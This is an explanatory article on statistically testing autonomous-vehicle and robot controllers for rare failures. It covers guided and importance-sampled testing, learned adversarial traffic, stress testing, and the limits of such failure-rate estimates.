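In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (October 2026) present a method that learns from data, without known equations, and accounts for hostile disturbances. It learns one value for safety and another for the task, and uses the safety value to cap the task value, so a larger reward cannot make up for danger. They prove that, once learning has converged in a system with finitely many states, the policy stays safe at all times. The proof does not apply to neural networks, and their tests with those showed violations close to zero but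 not always zero.

The proof assumes worst-case disturbances, but the printed equation for the safety value averages over random changes of state. Suppose a state has a safety value of 1 if all goes well and −1 after a failure, which has a probability of one in 1,000. The average is 0.998, which Rao and colleagues would count as safe because it is at least zero. To protect against that failure, the designer has to include it among the disturbances.

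## Testing vehicle and robot controllers for failures they rarely show

When there is no proof that a controller is safe, its designer has to rely on tests, and the less often the controller fails, the more testing it takes to measure its failure rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that an automated driving system crashed about once every 330 miles in a simulation of the Mcity test track in Michigan. Measuring that rate to within 10% takes about a hundred crashes, or 33,000 miles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, give the average US driver's rate as about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Measuring that rate with the same precision takes about 53 million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's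 driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. A 68% lower rate takes about three times as many miles to measure.

Simulation is cheaper than driving, but rare failures are still hard to find by random testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 training trials, the median robot fell about once in 110,000 trials. A test of 30,000 random trials would have had a 76% chance of showing no falls. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall takes about 330,000 trials, more than were used in training.

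### Learning from weaker versions

Before a controller becomes good, it passes through many worse versions that fail often. Uesato and colleagues use those failures to choose tests for the final version. They assume that the designer can set the starting conditions of a trial, such as the shape of a track or a robot's initial posture, but cannot control or observe the randomness that follows. The search works as follows:

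1. During training, record the starting conditions of each trial, the version of the controller and whether it failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict f(x), the probability that a given version fails from starting conditions x.
3. Draw a batch of starting conditions from their true distribution, and pick the one with the highest predicted probability of failure for the final version.
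4. Run the final version from there. If it succeeds, return to step 3 with a new batch.

Training produces the records anyway, so they require no extra trials. The search draws a new batch of starts each time because the predictor may be wrong about which start is most dangerous. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would keep repeating that start.

The predictor has to rank the starts correctly, but its probabilities can be far too high. Suppose an early version of the controller fails on 20% of awkward starts and 0.2% of ordinary ones, while the final version fails on 0.1% and 0.001%. A predictor that repeats the early version's figures overestimates the danger 200-fold, but it still ranks the awkward starts as more dangerous. The early version also produces 200 times as many failures per trial for the predictor to learn from.

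Uesato and colleagues tested the search on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall. They trained five controllers for each task. The table gives the median number of trials needed to find a failure, with the range over the five controllers in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

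For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. Guided testing took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

They also tried rerunning the starting conditions from which each controller had failed in training. For the median humanoid, this found a fall after about 10,000 trials. But one of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of those starting conditions and still fell in random tests, and the method did not help with the driving controllers. A controller can learn to handle the specific cases it failed without becoming safe in similar ones.

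### From a failure to a failure rate

Finding a crash after five guided trials does not mean that the car crashes on one track in five, because the search deliberately picks dangerous tracks. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw a start x from the true distribution, keep it as a test with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again. After n tests, the estimate is

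p̂ = (Z/n) Σ Cᵢ/√f(xᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in failure and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f over the true distribution of starts. Calculating Z only requires running the predictor, so it takes very little compute.

The square root appears because chance still affects the outcome after the starting condition is chosen. For a proposal distribution q, the average squared weighted outcome is the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q is proportional to p(x)√f(x). OFFER's formula has the same form, since an outcome that equals 1 with probability f has a root-mean-square size of √f. If two starting conditions are equally common, but one always leads to failure and the other does so 1% of the time, the best test plan picks the first only ten times as often as the second.

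Uesato and colleagues counted how many tests each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. For driving, guided testing needed 750 tests and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. These savings, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings in finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every common way of failing, while a search can stop at the first failure.

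Even a rough estimate can help a designer choose between controllers. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing recorded no falls for 36 of them, so those 36 could not be ranked. Guided testing selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected.

### When the predictor misleads

The method works badly if the final controller fails in ways that its earlier versions did not. Suppose a racing car's early versions often crashed on sharp bends but drove too slowly to lose control on crests. The final version is faster and crashes 1% of the time on each. Each kind of track makes up 1% of the total, and the car never crashes on the rest, so the true crash rate is 0.0002.

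| Track | Share of tracks | True crash probability | Predicted | Expected tests out of 1,000 | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 1% | 1% | 64% | 447 | 4.5 |
| Crest | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 5.6 | 0.056 |
| Other | 98% | 0% | 0.01% | 547 | 0 |

About 95% of such batches contain no crash on a crest, and their estimates average 0.0001, half the true rate. Most of the others contain one such crash, whose large weight raises the estimate to about 0.0019, more than nine times the true rate. The method is unbiased because the estimates average to the true rate over all batches, but a designer who runs only one batch will probably conclude that the car crashes half as often as it does.

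The estimate is unbiased only if the predictor gives every dangerous start a probability above zero. If it gave crests a probability of zero, the estimate would settle at 0.0001 no matter how many tests the designer ran.

Predictors trained on weaker controllers usually overestimate danger, which makes such omissions less likely. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues also used a predictor that raises its estimate for starts unlike any in the training records. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

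### Training the surrounding traffic

Testers can choose the track to test a racing car driving alone, but danger on a public road depends on what other drivers do from moment to moment. Feng and colleagues train the surrounding vehicles to create that danger. They start from a traffic model, based on recorded driving, that gives the natural probability of each manoeuvre every tenth of a second. Each vehicle has 33 options: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration.

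Most moments contain no useful information because nothing the nearby vehicles can do would affect the chance of a crash. Dense reinforcement learning cuts these uncritical states from the record and joins the critical ones together. A state is uncritical in theory if every available action leads to the same expected outcome. To identify these states in practice, Feng and colleagues use a model that gives a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second.

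In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in front of the test car and forced it to brake. Another vehicle changed lanes 2.8 seconds later, which led to the crash. The 28 time steps in between were not critical. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would have to pass information about the crash back through all of them, and their value estimates are mostly random early in training. Removing these steps from the record puts the lane change directly after the cut-in, so one update can connect the two.

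Feng and colleagues first trained the eight nearest vehicles to cause as many crashes as possible, with a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Editing removed 99.3% of the steps, including every step in 80.5% of the episodes. PPO learned to cause crashes from the edited record but made no progress with the full record. This result agrees with the theorem on gradient variance that Liu and Feng later discussed.

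### Dangerous traffic with a correct crash rate

Traffic that always attacks the test car can expose crashes but can't show how often they would happen in natural traffic. To measure that, Feng and colleagues let a neural network make only one decision. At each critical moment, their model identifies the most threatening vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets the probability of that manoeuvre. Everything else follows the natural traffic model.

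This keeps the importance weights manageable. In the earlier wind gust example, changing the gust probability on all 100 steps of a run reduced the effective sample size of 1,000 runs to below one. Changing it on only two steps would give an effective sample size of about 840.

The network learns to reduce the variance of the estimated crash rate, so the penalty for a crash depends on its importance weight. A crash that the learned traffic makes too rare has a large weight and therefore a large penalty, while a run without a crash has no penalty. If the network collects its own training data, it can therefore improve its score by avoiding crashes with large weights. When Feng and colleagues trained it that way, the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate. They instead collected the training data with a fixed policy that tried the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, and corrected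 for the difference between that policy and the network's.

The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Learned traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
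| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

In the first setting, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in learned traffic as in natural traffic, but testing was only 2,100 times faster. Reaching the required accuracy took about 290 crashes in learned traffic, compared with about 30 in natural traffic, because crashes with unequal weights each provide less information. The same learned traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a different driving system, about 1,000 times faster than natural testing.

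Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ with open-source driving software, on a 4 km highway loop and on the urban streets of Mcity. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which tracked the real car and controlled the virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the required accuracy after about 156 tests on the highway and 117 at Mcity, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic.

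Those speed-ups, of more than 100,000, are not comparable with the ones in the table. With the full traffic model, the track tests would have needed on the order of 10,000 laps even with learned traffic, so Feng and colleagues switched to a simpler model. The resulting crash rates apply to that simplified traffic. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover mistakes in detecting other vehicles.

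### Near misses and the seesaw

Training a controller on the failures found in testing commonly leads to what Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, calls the "seesaw problem". Developers train the controller to fix one fault, and later another side of the same fault or a completely new fault appears.

The 2026 test at simulated Mcity suggests how this could happen. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes kept rigidly to its right of way, which led to multiple crashes. If a car controlled by a neural network had the same fault, retraining it to yield could also change its behaviour in other situations. It might start braking for vehicles that pose no threat, and the drivers behind might hit it.

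| Type of crash | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| With an entering vehicle | 8 per million miles | 2 per million miles |
| From behind | 2 per million miles | 9 per million miles |
| Total | 10 per million miles | 11 per million miles |

With these invented figures, a test that only repeats the roundabout crashes would show a 75% improvement, although the car has become slightly more dangerous overall.

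Crash records make this worse because they show the controller what went wrong but often not what would have worked. A near miss includes a manoeuvre that avoided the crash. In simulated tests, near misses occur about a thousand times as often as crashes, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. Feng and colleagues had already proposed using the near misses from their test traffic to train better controllers.

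In a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, Liu and colleagues found that training on crashes and near misses together was more effective than training on crashes alone. The 90% improvement in safety performance that the university reports from Mcity is hard to interpret because neither its announcement nor the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars* defines safety performance or identifies the baseline. A picture caption in the announcement also says "up to 90%", which would make the figure the best result rather than a typical one.

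A 90% reduction in crashes per mile over all kinds of driving would be a very large improvement. But if the figure covers only a selected set of dangerous scenarios, some types of crash could have become more common while others became rarer, as in the table. Separate rates for each type of crash, measured in natural traffic or correctly reweighted, would distinguish the two cases.

Near misses can also be misleading as training data. A controller may pass close to other vehicles without crashing more often, so fewer near misses do not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Simulated near misses may also be unrealistic. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes generating near misses to improve crash prediction, and therefore includes a check that the simulated traffic stays statistically realistic.

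### Estimating a rate or looking for a likely failure

Uesato and colleagues' guided tests change only the start of a trial, and Feng and colleagues' traffic relies on a hand-built model of danger. Xu and colleagues' method, accelerated policy evaluation, learns which chance events to make more common at every step. It treats the environment as an opponent whose moves are those events, and estimates v(s), the probability of eventual failure from state s. It multiplies each event's natural probability by v(s′)/v(s), where s′ is the state that follows.

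Suppose a nearby car cuts in with probability 0.01. The chance of a later crash is 0.1 if the car cuts in and 0.001 if it stays in its lane. The overall chance of a crash is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199. The method therefore raises the probability of a cut-in to 0.01 × 0.1/0.00199, or about 0.50. This is the zero-variance distribution from the backbone section, applied to the environment's choices.

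Xu and colleagues prove that both v and the altered probabilities converge to the right values when a table can hold every state. In their small grid world, the method needed 552 episodes, about 35 times fewer than the 19,306 needed by plain simulation. Its episodes were about four times as long, so it needed only about nine times fewer simulated steps. For larger problems, they replace the tables with a Gaussian process for v and a neural network for the environment's choices, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

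This approach needs some early failures to learn from. The deep adaptive importance sampling of Corso and colleagues gets them by temporarily loosening the definition of failure. To test a controller that balances a pole, for example, it might first count the tenth of runs in which the pole tilts most as failures, and train the disturbances to produce more runs like them. It then repeats this with the worst tenth of the new runs, raising the threshold each time, until the runs it counts are real failures. Every run keeps an importance weight, so the final estimate applies to the natural disturbances.

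That approach works only if the designer can measure how close a run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues knew only whether each trial had failed, so they made the controller worse instead of making failure easier.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely run that ends in failure. In one application that Corso and colleagues describe, the learner controls a pedestrian's movements and the noise in a car's sensors, and receives a reward when the car hits the pedestrian. The method also considers the probability of the whole run, which discourages failures that depend on absurd behaviour, such as a pedestrian repeatedly leaping into traffic.

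One plausible failure may be all an engineer needs to find a fault. But the most likely single run need not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose a car can crash in two ways:

- A sudden stop by the car ahead leads to a crash through one sequence of events, with probability one in a million.
- A misjudged merge leads to a crash through 10,000 different sequences, each with probability one in a billion.

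An ideal stress test would report the sudden stop, because it is 1,000 times as likely as any particular merge sequence. Yet merging causes ten times as many crashes, because the probabilities of all the merge sequences add up to ten in a million. Fixing only the sudden stop would therefore remove 9% of the crashes.

Corso and colleagues compared their method, which uses several proposal distributions, with adaptive stress testing on an inverted pendulum. They found that adaptive stress testing concentrated on one kind of failure, while their method came close to the full distribution of failures.

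### When a whole class of failures is missing

A stress test that has stopped finding new failures may still have missed some, because the search can keep returning to the same region of test conditions. The number of different failures it finds depends on the search method as well as the controller. Importance weights can correct for testing some conditions more often than they occur in operation, but they cannot account for failures that never occurred in the tests.

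The usual measure of precision does not reveal this problem. In the racing example, the estimated error is calculated from the spread of the weighted results. A batch without a crash on a crest has a narrower spread than a batch with one, so the estimate looks more precise when it leaves out half of the danger. A test that stops as soon as its estimated error is small enough is therefore more likely to stop before it finds such a crash.

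A common safeguard is to draw some tests from the natural distribution. If half of them come from it, no weight can exceed 2, which limits the variance. But the natural tests find a class of failure that the other tests miss only at its natural rate. If that class causes one failure in a million natural runs, a batch of 10,000 tests, half of them natural, has about a 0.5% chance of including one.

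Natural tests also cannot reveal failures that occur only under conditions the simulator omits. Feng and colleagues varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather, so their estimate leaves out crashes caused by rain hiding the lane markings. They suggest adding weather to the model, which would require recorded data on how often each weather condition occurs.

The best check is to compare the guided estimate with one from a very large number of ordinary tests. Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million episodes in natural traffic and found that their method matched the rate of each crash type to within the precision of the test. Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million ordinary trials of the humanoid. But for a controller that fails once in a billion runs, measuring the rate to within 10% would take about 100 billion ordinary runs. An engineer could instead validate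 the method on a weaker controller, but the stronger one may fail in different ways.
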